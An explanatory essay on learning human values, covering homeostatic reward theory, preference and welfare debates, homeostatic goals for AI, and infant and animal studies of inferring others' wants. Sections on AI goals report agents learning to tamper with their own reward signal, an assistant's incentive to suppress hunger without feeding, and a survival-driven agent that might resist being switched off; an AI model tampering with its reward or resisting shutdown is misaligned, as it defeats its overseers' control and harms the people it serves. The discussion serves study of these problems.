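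An assistant that tracks Maria's deficit will serve her the right number of bowls whether or not she has eaten lunch. A simpler method is to count bowls and remember that the first is worth 5, the second 3 and the third 1, but this works only when she has eaten lunch. If she skips it and comes home five units short, her bowls are worth 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and an assistant that counts will stop serving her two bowls too soon.

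Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an ordinary reward function can express a task only if the present state includes everything relevant from the past. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) applies this to homeostatic regulation by adding a "stock" to the state, which is a running record of what the agent has accumulated. It arrives at the same reward that Keramati and Gutkin had designed.

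The learner must also allow for the possibility that a person gets too much of something good. In some earlier models, the reward from food was the size of the meal multiplied by the animal's hunger, so a bigger meal was always better. If the reward is instead the reduction in squared distance from a set point, and Maria starts three units below hers, a serving of six units is worth nothing because it leaves her three units above it.

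One need can also change the value of meeting another. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula raises each deficit to a power *n*, adds the results and takes the *m*th root. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, this gives the squared deficit when hunger is the only need. But if Maria is also four units short of water, her first bowl of pasta is worth about 1.9 instead of 5. An assistant that learned the value of food when she wasn't thirsty would overestimate how much she wants it now.

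Some behaviour makes sense only as preparation for an expected deficit. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The animals' temperature fell less and less over that time. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. An observer that tracked only present deficits might conclude that the animals preferred a temperature above normal.

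What an animal works for can differ from what its body needs. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Yet the total amount of water determined when they stopped, whichever way it reached them. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that reward depends on an estimate, based on taste, of what food or drink will do for the body, while fullness depends on what it actually does. This would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories.

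### The same rewards for three reasons

Taste makes it harder to use this theory to help someone, because several explanations can fit the same behavior. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus to the reward from delicious food. They show that, for meals of a given size, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the animal's set point or making it feel hungrier than it is. With a bonus of 2, Maria's evening has at least these three explanations.

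| Explanation | Value of bowls 1 to 5 | Bowls her body needs |
|---|---|---|
| She is three units short and the pasta is delicious | 7, 5, 3, 1, −1 | 3 |
| She is four units short | 7, 5, 3, 1, −1 | 4 |
| She is three units short but feels four units short | 7, 5, 3, 1, −1 | 3 |

In each case she will eat four bowls if she can. A different experiment could show whether taste is the reason. Suppose the assistant serves the pasta in half-size bowls and the taste bonus is still 2 per bowl. If she is three units short and loves the taste, she will eat ten, which equals five full bowls. If she is four units short and doesn't care about the taste, she will stop after eight.

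The other two explanations are harder to separate. The drive depends only on the gap between the set point and the state she senses, so raising the set point by one unit has the same effect as underestimating the state by one unit. We can't distinguish the two from any record of what she eats, although we might with a blood test.

Keramati and Gutkin treat eating past the set point as irrational, and as a possible route to obesity. Many people would say that eating too much delicious pasta now and then is one of the pleasures of life. This is a disagreement about welfare, and neither a theory of how bodies regulate themselves nor a complete set of measurements can resolve it.

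A deeper objection to using set points as a guide comes from settling-point theories, according to which an apparent target may be just the level at which opposing forces balance. Keramati and Gutkin answer that one can always rewrite such a system mathematically as if it had a set point. This answer works well for predicting behaviour, but less well for deciding how to help someone. If Maria's weight settles at a new level after a year of desk work, that gives the assistant no reason to keep it there.

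The theory also leaves out much of what people care about. Keramati and Gutkin say it covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and that extending it to social rewards or novelty remains a key challenge. They also note that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their offspring. Later work has developed the theory mainly for the kinds of reward it already covered, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

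### Choices, preferences and welfare

Economists have argued for decades about how preferences relate to welfare. If someone's choices are consistent enough, a utility function can represent the preferences they reveal, and economists often treat higher values of this function as better for the person.

Whether this is reasonable depends partly on what a preference is. Behaviourists treat a preference as just a summary of choices, while mentalists treat it as a state of mind that helps to cause them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes the mentalist view in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), arguing that a preference is a person's overall comparative evaluation of the options. Choices don't show this evaluation directly, because they also depend on beliefs, as with Maria's thermostat.

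Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend mentalism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016) by comparing economics with other sciences. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories need electrons to explain observations. If the best theories of choice need preferences and beliefs, economists have the same kind of reason to accept that preferences and beliefs exist. They can then also use evidence other than choices, such as findings from psychology.

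A description of Maria that leaves out her mental states is of little use to her assistant. Suppose she is allergic to nuts and takes a slice of cake without knowing that it contains them. If her preference is whatever she chooses, she has made no mistake and the assistant has no reason to warn her. A behaviourist may still think it safer to leave mental states out, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choices alone can't determine them. That is enough for an economist predicting how a tax will affect cake sales, who needs only a good summary of what people buy.

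Even when preferences are understood as mental states, they can differ from welfare. Maria, for example, may prefer to look after her father although a holiday would be better for her. Hausman therefore treats preferences as evidence about welfare. They are good evidence only when people are concerned with their own interests, well informed and good at judging what benefits them.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to do welfare economics without relying on mental states. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they record each choice together with the circumstances that might have influenced it, such as the order of the options. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Maria takes the cake when it is next to the till and the apple when it isn't, but would always take either over a stale roll. By this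 rule, the cake and the apple are both better than the roll, but neither is better than the other.

This would be a sensible rule for a cautious assistant, since it doesn't invent a ranking where choices conflict. But it gives no advice in those cases, when people might want some. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices that other evidence shows to be mistaken, such as when the person misunderstood the options. The more choices economists discard, the more the result depends on their view of what counts as a mistake.

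Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden's *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticises this idea of correcting for mistakes. It argues that much of behavioural welfare economics imagines a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The shell causes errors, and the economist has to work out what the inner agent wants. But there is little psychological evidence for such an agent. Someone could reason flawlessly and still feel more like cake when it is at the front of the counter. Correcting errors of reasoning would not remove that effect or reveal a true preference between cake and apples.

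The criticism also applies to IRL, which is used to recover a reward function, its version of the inner agent, from behavior distorted by noise and bias. If some of Maria's preferences form only when she sees the counter, an IRL system will still produce a number for them.

Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. The example of the nuts in the cake supports him. Maria has a false belief about the cake and cares about staying alive, so the assistant can tell that she is making a mistake without a complete ranking of her desserts. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's argument is much stronger when there is no false belief to correct, as with the position of the cake.

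### Values as feelings

Some researchers think the way to fix the concept of preference is to look inside the person. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes the usual definition of a preference as a function that takes the state of a person and the world and returns a choice. This definition leaves out how the person arrives at the choice.

Sotala gives several cases where people's choices don't reflect what they prefer or enjoy. In a psychological test called "Less Is More", children see one tray with five treats and another with two, and they receive the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. Someone inferring their preferences from these choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats, which they surely don't. Wanting and liking also rely on separate processes in the brain, so people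 can feel driven to do things they don't enjoy.

A record of preferences also doesn't show how to extend them to new situations. Under American law, landowners once controlled everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. A system trained only on people's preference for ownership to extend upwards forever couldn't have reached that conclusion.

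Sotala proposes instead that values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards in the past, and that feelings mark how good or bad each concept is. A concept in this sense is a region in a person's internal map of situations. It can be unconscious, and the person doesn't need a word for it. Sotala's example from machine learning is an AI that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. It came to represent positions in Space Invaders close together if they were equally promising, even when they looked quite different on the screen.

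The feelings have to change with circumstances. Rats usually dislike very salty food, but rats deprived of salt start to want such food, even before they have tasted it while deprived. Keramati and Gutkin's theory includes this kind of change, and other researchers have since applied it to salt appetite in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*.

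An assistant built on Sotala's definition would first find out what Maria finds rewarding and then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them. It would judge an unfamiliar outcome by estimating how rewarding she would find living with it. It would also apply her current values to its own plans, so it couldn't satisfy her by rewriting her brain unless she approved of that.

Sotala describes how someone who is afraid of snakes may begin to avoid zoos, and then any situation that might lead to an invitation to a zoo. He offers this as evidence that feelings spread between concepts, as his theory predicts. But it also means that a dread of such invitations counts as one of the person's values, and an assistant that honoured it would make the phobia worse. One could add that the person has bad feelings about being phobic, as Sotala does for a drug addict who wants to quit, but this doesn't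 show which feeling should take priority. Sotala concedes that his framework doesn't fully explain inner conflict, and that he favours liking over wanting on the basis of intuition.

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, look for values in the emotions people share with other mammals. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. For the mammalian values, they use a list by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven of seven emotional systems in mammalian brains: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Care, grief and play are social, so the list includes some of what Keramati and Gutkin's theory leaves out.

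Sarma and Hay propose the seven systems as a prior for value learning. A better prior would let an AI learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. They also hope that a shared foundation would make some disagreements easier to resolve. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, the first may like spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both.

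In one of Sarma and Hay's examples, a household robot notices that the family cat is nutritious and cooks it. A robot with a prior that people have a system for care might guess that they could become attached to an animal. But which animals are pets and which are food is largely a matter of culture, and Sarma and Hay point out that on a farm the same animal can be both. So the prior helps least with telling pets from food, which is what the robot most needs to do. Having a system for rage also doesn't mean that people want help being angry. Sarma and Hay don't claim that mammalian values are the same as human ones. They suggest testing their idea by inferring goals from videos of people and of other mammals and comparing the results, although this would face the usual problems of inferring goals from behaviour.

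### What preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the broadest case against relying on preferences. They call preference a "thin" concept because it means only that one option is better than another. The word could refer to a tendency to choose, a feeling of liking or a considered judgement. Concepts such as health, beauty or honesty are "thick" because they also describe what is good about something.

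The difference matters when new options appear. Suppose Maria and a colleague both choose the apple over the cake, Maria for her health and the colleague because he is vegan and the cake contains eggs. Their rankings are identical, but if the canteen introduces a vegan cake, he may well switch while she sticks with the apple. The assistant could predict this only if it knew their reasons. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people construct preferences from reasons and values like these, so a system that learns only the preferences will often generalise them badly.

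They also argue that some values have no common scale. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Perhaps neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. Philosophers often test for this by slightly improving one option. If the two were equal, an extra hundred euros a year in the richer country should make moving there the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

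Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, then weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and finally decides. The second stage can leave some options unranked. People don't always have to go through all three stages, since habit can replace them.

This is more realistic than a single reward function, but it makes the learner's task harder. Behaviour does not determine how to divide a person into two parts, and even more combinations fit when there are three. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal people's values. They suggest narrowing the possibilities by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, which would give more weight to choices made after long thought. That might help with a choice of pension plan,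 but it is another assumption that the designers have to supply.

They also question whether an assistant should try to satisfy preferences. In their view, AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have agreed on. In the pasta example, a waiter should bring Maria a fourth bowl if she orders one, a dietitian might advise against it, and a nurse managing her blood sugar would measure it first. Each job needs a different description of Maria, one that would be wrong for the other jobs. But an assistant in her home has no such settled role, so someone still has to decide what a good assistant would do.

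### Homeostatic goals for AI

An AI can understand Maria's needs without having needs of its own, but some researchers think it should have them. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems should pursue several goals that each have a set point, instead of maximising anything without limit. He suggests penalising the square of each deviation. Being four units short of one goal then gives a penalty of 16, while being two units short on each of two goals gives a penalty of 8, so the system has a reason to keep its goals in balance. An AI with a target of 100 paperclips would stop at about 100, and Pihlakas expects it to have little reason to resist new instructions once its goals are met.

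He admits there are open problems. A system that balanced its goals at every moment would waste its time running between food and water. If it could never reach one of its set points, that goal might take up all its attention. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024), which he wrote with Joel Pyykkö, presents small simulated worlds they built for testing such goals.

A system that understands a set point in words may still fail to keep to it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple tasks such as keeping one or two numbers near a target for 100 steps. At each step, the model chose how much to add while random changes pushed the number up or down. The instructions explained the goal, and the model received separate scores for consuming, for having too little and for having too much.

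The models clearly understood the goals and often did well for tens of steps, but then they tended to drift into repeating themselves or pushing one number ever higher, especially when they had more than one goal. This lost them points, so they weren't exploiting a flaw in the scoring. These models had the concept of a target in language but didn't reliably act on it, though the much stronger models released since may do better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the numbers could equally represent the state of a human body, in which case the drift would harm the person in the system's care.

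Set points also don't prevent a system from tampering with its own needs. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents received a reward for finishing and another whenever the sum of the squares of their three simulated needs fell. Each need started at 0.5, so relieving them could never earn more than 0.75 in total, just as Maria's pasta could never earn more than 9. Metoyer also gave the agents an easy action that reset all three needs at once. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 with it.

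The agents didn't learn the strategy that would have earned the most reward, which Metoyer calculated was to press the reset once or twice and then finish the task. The easy reward seems to have stopped them from learning it, and a penalty of 0.1 for each press was enough to restore the task in every run. So a limit on the reward limits what an agent can gain by tampering, but it doesn't ensure that training will produce the intended behaviour. An assistant rewarded for lowering Maria's hunger could have a similar incentive to tamper, since an appetite suppressant would lower the reading without feeding her.

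Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope that homeostasis could make AI systems care about others. They imagine agents that can be damaged and die. To survive in an unpredictable world, such an agent would try to increase its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence its future situation. Other agents can increase or reduce its options, so it would need to understand them and would often benefit from keeping them safe. It might come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. Other researchers have tried a more direct method, coupling simulated agents to one another's bodily state.

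Christov-Moore and colleagues offer an argument and outline a framework for testing it. The argument's weak point is that this kind of care depends on what the other agent can contribute. Maria's elderly father can do little to expand a robot's future options, but he most needs its care. An agent that wants to survive might also resist being switched off.

Christov-Moore and colleagues' proposal conflicts with Pihlakas's on this last point. Pihlakas expects a homeostatic agent to rest once its needs are met, which would make it easy to interrupt. Christov-Moore and colleagues' agent always has a reason to seek more control over its future, because more control makes it safer. Both count as homeostatic, so a designer who asked for "homeostasis" could get either.

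## Can infants and animals work out what others want without words?

Neither ten-month-old babies nor jays can talk about preferences. If either can work out what another individual wants, a mind can represent wants without words for them. This is hard to test because wants and habits usually lead to the same behaviour, so psychologists set up situations in which the two would lead to different behaviour.

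### Babies watching others choose

In 1998, Amanda Woodward published what became the standard test. Infants of six and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. The toys then changed places, and the hand either followed its old path to the other toy or took a new path to the same toy as before. According to *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review of this research, infants looked longer when the hand went to the other toy. Babies tend to look longer at things they didn't expect, so they had apparently understood that the reach was aimed at the toy rather than at a spot on the table. Later studies found similar results at five months.

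*Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains that longer looking shows only that infants can tell two events apart using what they learned earlier. They might only have learned to associate the hand with the toy. But *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* reports that when the toy is alone on the table at first, infants typically don't look longer if the hand later picks a new toy instead. An association should form in that case too. Preference explains the difference better, since taking the only toy available gives little evidence of which toy someone prefers.

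Infants could use another shortcut and judge what someone likes by how often they choose it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) controlled for this in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. They showed 80 infants animations in which a circle reached a square and a triangle equally often, but with different amounts of effort. In the first experiment, with 24 infants, the circle jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back from a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. Then it stood between the two on level ground. Infants looked for an average of 28 seconds when it went to the square and 22 seconds when it went to the triangle, so they seem to have expected it to choose the triangle.

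The researchers then changed what made the journey hard. They showed another 24 infants ramps of different steepness and 32 others gaps of different width. Both groups again looked longer when the circle chose the square. No single feature, such as height or path length, can explain all three results. The effect was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations, but it appeared in every experiment.

An infant who understands preferences should also see that other people's can differ from its own. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested this with 14- and 18-month-olds. An experimenter tasted crackers and broccoli, looked happy about one and disgusted by the other, and then asked the child for some food. Nearly all the children preferred crackers. If the experimenter had liked the crackers, both age groups gave her crackers, but a child could do this just by offering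 its own favourite. If she had liked the broccoli, only the 18-month-olds gave her broccoli. Doan and Denison (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, later based a study on this procedure, testing whether training could help infants start to offer what the other person likes.

At 18 months, children can also recognise a goal that they have never seen anyone achieve. Meltzoff (1995) let them watch an adult try and fail to do something, such as pull a toy apart. The children then tended to do it successfully themselves, but not after watching a mechanical device make similar movements.

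### Helpers, hinderers and failed replications

These results seem to show that children understand other people's wants by the middle of their second year. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) noted that the evidence conflicted on when this understanding develops, partly because studies of helping suggested an earlier age. In the most famous of these studies, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) showed infants a wooden figure struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers then offered the infants both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

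ManyBabies, a collaboration of infant laboratories, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories, with 567 infants in the final analysis. Of those who saw the climbing figure, 49 per cent chose the helper, about what would be expected by chance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, which reports the results, concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or doesn't exist.

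This is strong evidence against the original finding, but weaker evidence against the idea that infants understand goals. To pass the test, an infant has to understand what the climber wants, prefer the character who helped, remember which one that was and reach for it. A failure at any of these steps would give the same result. Reaching may itself be a problem, because in *Do Infants Prefer Similar Others?*, another failed replication that used a choice between puppets, most infants kept choosing the puppet on the same side.

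Studies of whether infants understand beliefs have had similar trouble. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) repeated three tests of theory of mind, with mixed results. They confirmed that two-year-olds are sensitive to another person's ignorance. Their 18-month-olds behaved like those in the original study, but they ran only one of the two conditions needed to show that theory of mind explained the behaviour. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) describe a replication crisis in research on whether infants understand false beliefs. The evidence that babies track goals is therefore considerably better than the evidence that they track beliefs, and an observer needs to track both to distinguish what people want from what they do by mistake.

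### Planning in reverse

Liu and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of how agents decide. Reaching a target gives the agent a reward *R*, the journey has a cost *C*, and the agent tries to maximise its utility,

*U* = *R* − *C*.

Suppose jumping the low, medium and high barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, and staying put is worth 0. The circle jumped the low barrier for the square but not the medium one, so the square must be worth between 1 and 2. By the same reasoning, the triangle must be worth between 2 and 3. On level ground the two take the same effort to reach, so the circle should choose the triangle.

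Real agents are less consistent than this, so the full model assumes they only tend to choose the better action. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer rewards and costs from their actions, much as Bayesian IRL does.

Psychologists call these assumptions about costs and rewards the naive utility calculus. The method of running a model of planning backwards comes from earlier work on adults. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animated figures moving around obstacles and asked which goal each figure was heading for. A model that used this method, and assumed the figures planned more or less rationally, gave answers close to people's. Julian Jara-Ettinger explicitly connected this idea to machine learning in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019). On this account, we predict people's actions by running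 a reinforcement-learning model with the beliefs and desires we think they have, and we infer their beliefs and desires by running it in reverse.

If infants do something like this, they already have a decision model. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't get such a model from behaviour alone. Assuming that agents work harder for things they value more plays the same role as assuming that β is positive. Liu and colleagues don't know where infants get this assumption. They may have it from the beginning or learn it by watching others and moving their own bodies, although ten-month-olds can't yet jump over anything themselves.

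Liu and colleagues compared the model with simpler ones based only on costs, only on rewards or on particular visual cues. Only the full model explained all their results and several earlier ones, including Woodward's. This is good evidence that infants' expectations depend on something like cost and something like value, and that these apply to more than one kind of obstacle.

The experiment doesn't show that infants calculate rewards and subtract effort, because the looking times show only that they rank the triangle above the square. An infant might just remember the hardest journey the circle made to each target and expect it to choose the one that took more effort. A further experiment could test this by having the circle jump a low barrier for each target, then turn back from a medium barrier in front of the square and a high one in front of the triangle. If the low, medium and high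 barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the square is worth between 1 and 2 units and the triangle between 1 and 3. An infant who weighs reward against effort should therefore still expect the circle to prefer the triangle, while one who remembers only the hardest journeys should have no expectation, because the circle jumped the same low barrier for both.

The names of the variables are also the researchers' interpretation. Liu and colleagues say that infants could be thinking of cost as the effort an agent feels or as physical force. In the experiment with gaps, infants first saw a ball fall in and shatter, so they might have been thinking of danger. The circle could always see what was in its way, so the experiments test whether infants can infer wants when the agent's beliefs are correct. They don't show what an infant would expect of someone like Maria, who misunderstands her thermostat.

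### Feeding a mate and freeing a cagemate

Male Eurasian jays feed their partners during courtship. A female who has eaten a lot of one food wants less of it but still wants other foods, an effect psychologists call specific satiety. In 2013, Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues in Cambridge tested whether males take this into account. A male watched his partner eat her fill of either wax moth larvae or mealworms. The researchers then repeatedly let him take either a wax moth larva or a mealworm, which he could eat, hide or pass to her through a mesh window. Males shared less of the food their partner had already eaten.

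*Can male Eurasian jays disengage from their own current desire* (Ostojić, Legg and colleagues, 2014) describes two controls from that study. Males that hadn't seen what their partner ate didn't adjust what they shared, even though they could see how she behaved during sharing. When males could choose food only for themselves, seeing her eat didn't change their choices, so watching her hadn't put them off that food. A male therefore seems to keep track of what his partner has eaten separately from what he wants himself.

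In the 2014 study, the researchers also let the males eat their fill of one food. When both birds had eaten the same food, the nine males shared less of it. When they had eaten different foods, the males' sharing showed no clear pattern. Ostojić and colleagues concluded that males take their partner's desires into account but are biased by their own, as people are. But the numbers were very small. When both birds were full of wax moth larvae, the males shared, in total, three of the 180 items they could have taken.

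In both studies, the experimenters knew what the female had eaten and might have unintentionally influenced the male. Ostojić, Legg and colleagues, in *Experimenter expectancy bias does not explain Eurasian jays’ (Garrulus glandarius) performance*, repeated the original test with an experimenter who didn't know, and found the same effect in the six pairs they could analyse (p = 0.031). The lowest p-value this kind of test can give with six pairs is about 0.016. *Male New Zealand robins (Petroica longipes) cater to their mate’s desire* reports a similar ability in wild birds.

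Chimpanzees can match their help to a specific task. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2012), in *Chimpanzees' flexible targeted helping based on an understanding of conspecifics' goals*, gave one chimpanzee seven objects while another, in the next booth, needed a particular tool, such as a stick or a straw, to get juice. Helpers who could see the task usually handed over a suitable tool. Those who couldn't see it had to guess. One of them, Cleo, offered a straw, a hose and a brush before passing the stick her partner needed.

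The chimpanzees rarely helped unless their partner requested it, as Scientific American's *Chimpanzees Help, But Only When Asked* points out. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* lists other explanations for this kind of help. The helper may want to stop the begging, or the partner's gestures may draw attention to the equipment. Claudio Tennie and colleagues tested the second idea with an action that gave the partner access to food in one condition and blocked it in another. The chimpanzees were equally willing to do it in both. Neither explanation accounts for choosing the right tool, but a helper could choose it by noticing which tool she would use herself.

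Rats will also free a trapped companion. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) put one rat in a narrow tube with a door that opened only from outside, and let its cagemate roam around it. Over 12 days, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 when the tube was empty or held a toy. But a rat could do this without representing what the trapped rat wants. It might open the door because it finds the other's distress unpleasant or, as Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014, because it wants company. The rats' behaviour is compatible with the simpler kind of empathy in Cannell's account, in which innate circuits respond to signs of emotion.

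### Could rules about behaviour explain it?

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has long argued that experiments like these can't show that animals understand mental states. Even an animal that does understand them has to start from something it can observe. It sees its partner eat, infers that she is full and predicts that she will refuse more. An animal with a rule that leads straight from what it saw to what she will do would make the same prediction. For the jays, the rule could be "feed the female what you have not seen her eat". The first animal uses *f*, which contains a variable for what the other wants, while the second uses only the mapping *g*.

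Ostojić and her colleagues have given several replies. According to their original paper, as quoted by Cobb (2013), males were very unlikely to have learned such a rule from whether females accepted their food, because they would then have succeeded without seeing the meal. This doesn't exclude an inherited rule. *Desire-state attribution* (Ostojić, Cheke and colleagues, 2016) added that a male's own appetite shouldn't matter if he follows a simple rule, but it did affect his sharing. However, a male can share only what he has picked up, and in the 2014 study his own appetite influenced which food he took. The effect on sharing could therefore have arisen before he considered his partner.

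Better tests would vary something that is relevant to the female's appetite but not to the simple rule. Ostojić and colleagues suggest testing whether males respond to how much she has eaten, to which food they have seen her prefer, or to what they can infer she ate without seeing her eat it. Researchers could also wait until she is hungry again. A male who tracks her appetite should then go back to sharing the original food, while one who follows the simple rule should not.

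Legg, Ostojic and Clayton (2015), in *Do Eurasian jays attribute desires to others?*, say that an ability to represent desires shouldn't be limited to a single behaviour or context, such as feeding a mate. Jays hide food, and other jays steal it, so they would benefit from hiding whatever the bird watching them doesn't want. An earlier study found that they did this. But the jays hiding food seemed to do it even when they hadn't seen what the other bird ate, which suggests that they were responding to its behaviour.

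Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, ran five experiments on hiding food and found no clear sign that jays considered what a watching bird wanted or could see. In four of their seven tests, the difference wasn't in the predicted direction. Most of the analyses included only seven birds, so they could have missed a small effect, and the birds were about five years older than those in the earlier studies. The result makes it less likely that jays have a general understanding of desire, but it doesn't refute the food-sharing experiments.

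The psychologist Andrew Whiten also developed a theoretical reply to Povinelli, which applies the argument from economy to animals. If four signs of a partner's hunger each help predict five things she might do, a variable for hunger replaces 20 separate rules with nine links. Povinelli could answer that such a variable needn't be a concept of a mental state. That matters for whether animals think about minds, but it matters less for value learning, where the important question is whether the variable functions as a preference. The food-sharing experiments show one sign affecting one action, so they provide little evidence of a shared variable.

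Other experiments try to prevent animals from using rules they could have learned by watching others. In *Great apes use self-experience* (2019), Fumihiro Kano and colleagues let apes discover whether a barrier that looked the same from a distance was opaque or see-through up close. The apes then watched a film in which a person was behind the barrier while an object moved. Apes who had found the barrier opaque tended to look where the person had last seen the object, as if they expected a search there. They had not seen anyone else use the barrier, so they must have relied on their own experience of it. Researchers could test desire in a similar way by letting a male jay discover that a new food is unusually filling, then checking whether he expects a partner who has eaten a little of it to be full.

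### What the bonobos knew

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, studied knowledge rather than desire, but their experiment started a useful argument about what such results show. An experimenter hid food under one of three cups while a bonobo watched. A partner sat opposite, and the bonobo received the food if he found it. During the hiding, the partner either watched through a window in a barrier or had his view blocked by a solid one. He then waited ten seconds, asking aloud where the food was. Three male bonobos each did 24 trials with each barrier. They pointed faster and more often when the partner hadn't seen the hiding. The odds that they pointed when he had seen it were about 0.3 times the odds when he hadn't.

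The sample was only three bonobos. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, said in a Michigan Public report (2025) that at least two of them showed the effect. One of the three, Kanzi, had learned to communicate with symbols, so he isn't an ideal example of a mind without language.

In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) argues that ordinary learning from rewards could explain the result. During training, the bonobos had learned that they would get the food without pointing if their partner had seen where it was hidden. If he hadn't, he would find it by chance only a third of the time, so they had more to gain by pointing. Townrow and Krupenye found no evidence that the bonobos learned during the experiment, but this doesn't rule out earlier learning. Tauzin and colleagues gave apes and human infants a task that was new to both, and only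 the infants pointed in a way that gave an ignorant partner more useful information.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, argue that the bonobos may have pointed because they had no expectation about what their partner would do, rather than because they thought he was ignorant. They imagine a prisoner in a dungeon who sees a stranger pass by the window, near the key. The prisoner would bang on the window and point at the key without any idea of what the stranger knew. Royka and Santos suggest testing whether bonobos expect an ignorant person to look for information, or are surprised when such a person finds food on the first try among 50 hiding places.

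Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, accept that their experiment alone can't rule this out, and they endorse the proposed tests. They still think their interpretation fits better with other studies, such as Kano's, in which apes seem to track beliefs. The distinction matters for an assistant too. An assistant that doesn't know what Maria believes about her thermostat has no reason to expect any particular mistake, but one that represents her false belief can predict that she will turn the dial too high.

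### Between behaviour rules and mind-reading

Some researchers think infants understand actions without memorising rules about behaviour or thinking about minds. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra (2003) call one such way the teleological stance. The observer relates an action to a goal and to the physical situation, and assumes that the action is an efficient way to reach that goal. The observer can then infer any one of the three from the other two. For example, infants about a year old watched a ball jump over a barrier to reach another ball. Once the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the ball kept jumping than if it went straight there. They don't need to think that the ball wants or believes anything to recognise that jumping is no longer an efficient way to reach the other ball.

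This goes beyond a fixed rule because it predicts an action the infants haven't seen before. It could also explain Liu and colleagues' results if the observer ranks goals by the effort an agent spends on them. But it uses the actual situation, not the agent's view of it. If Maria's assistant assumed she was acting efficiently and knew how her boiler worked, it would conclude that her goal was a room at 28 degrees.

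Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's minimal theory of mind (2013) adds a simple substitute for belief. An observer keeps track of where each agent last encountered an object, and expects the agent to act as if it were still there. Butterfill and Apperly call this relation between agent, object and location "registration". By tracking it, the observer can predict that someone will search in the wrong place, without having to represent a belief as such. The theory also treats goals simply, as outcomes that actions are directed towards. A full concept of desire would also cover wishes about states of affairs, including ones that conflict with reality.

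The theory also predicts that such an observer can track where an agent last saw something, but not that the agent may think of the same thing in two different ways. If someone didn't realise that Clark Kent was Superman, for example, the observer couldn't represent that mistake. Researchers can test for failures like this to find out whether an infant or animal is using registration or something closer to an adult's concept of belief.

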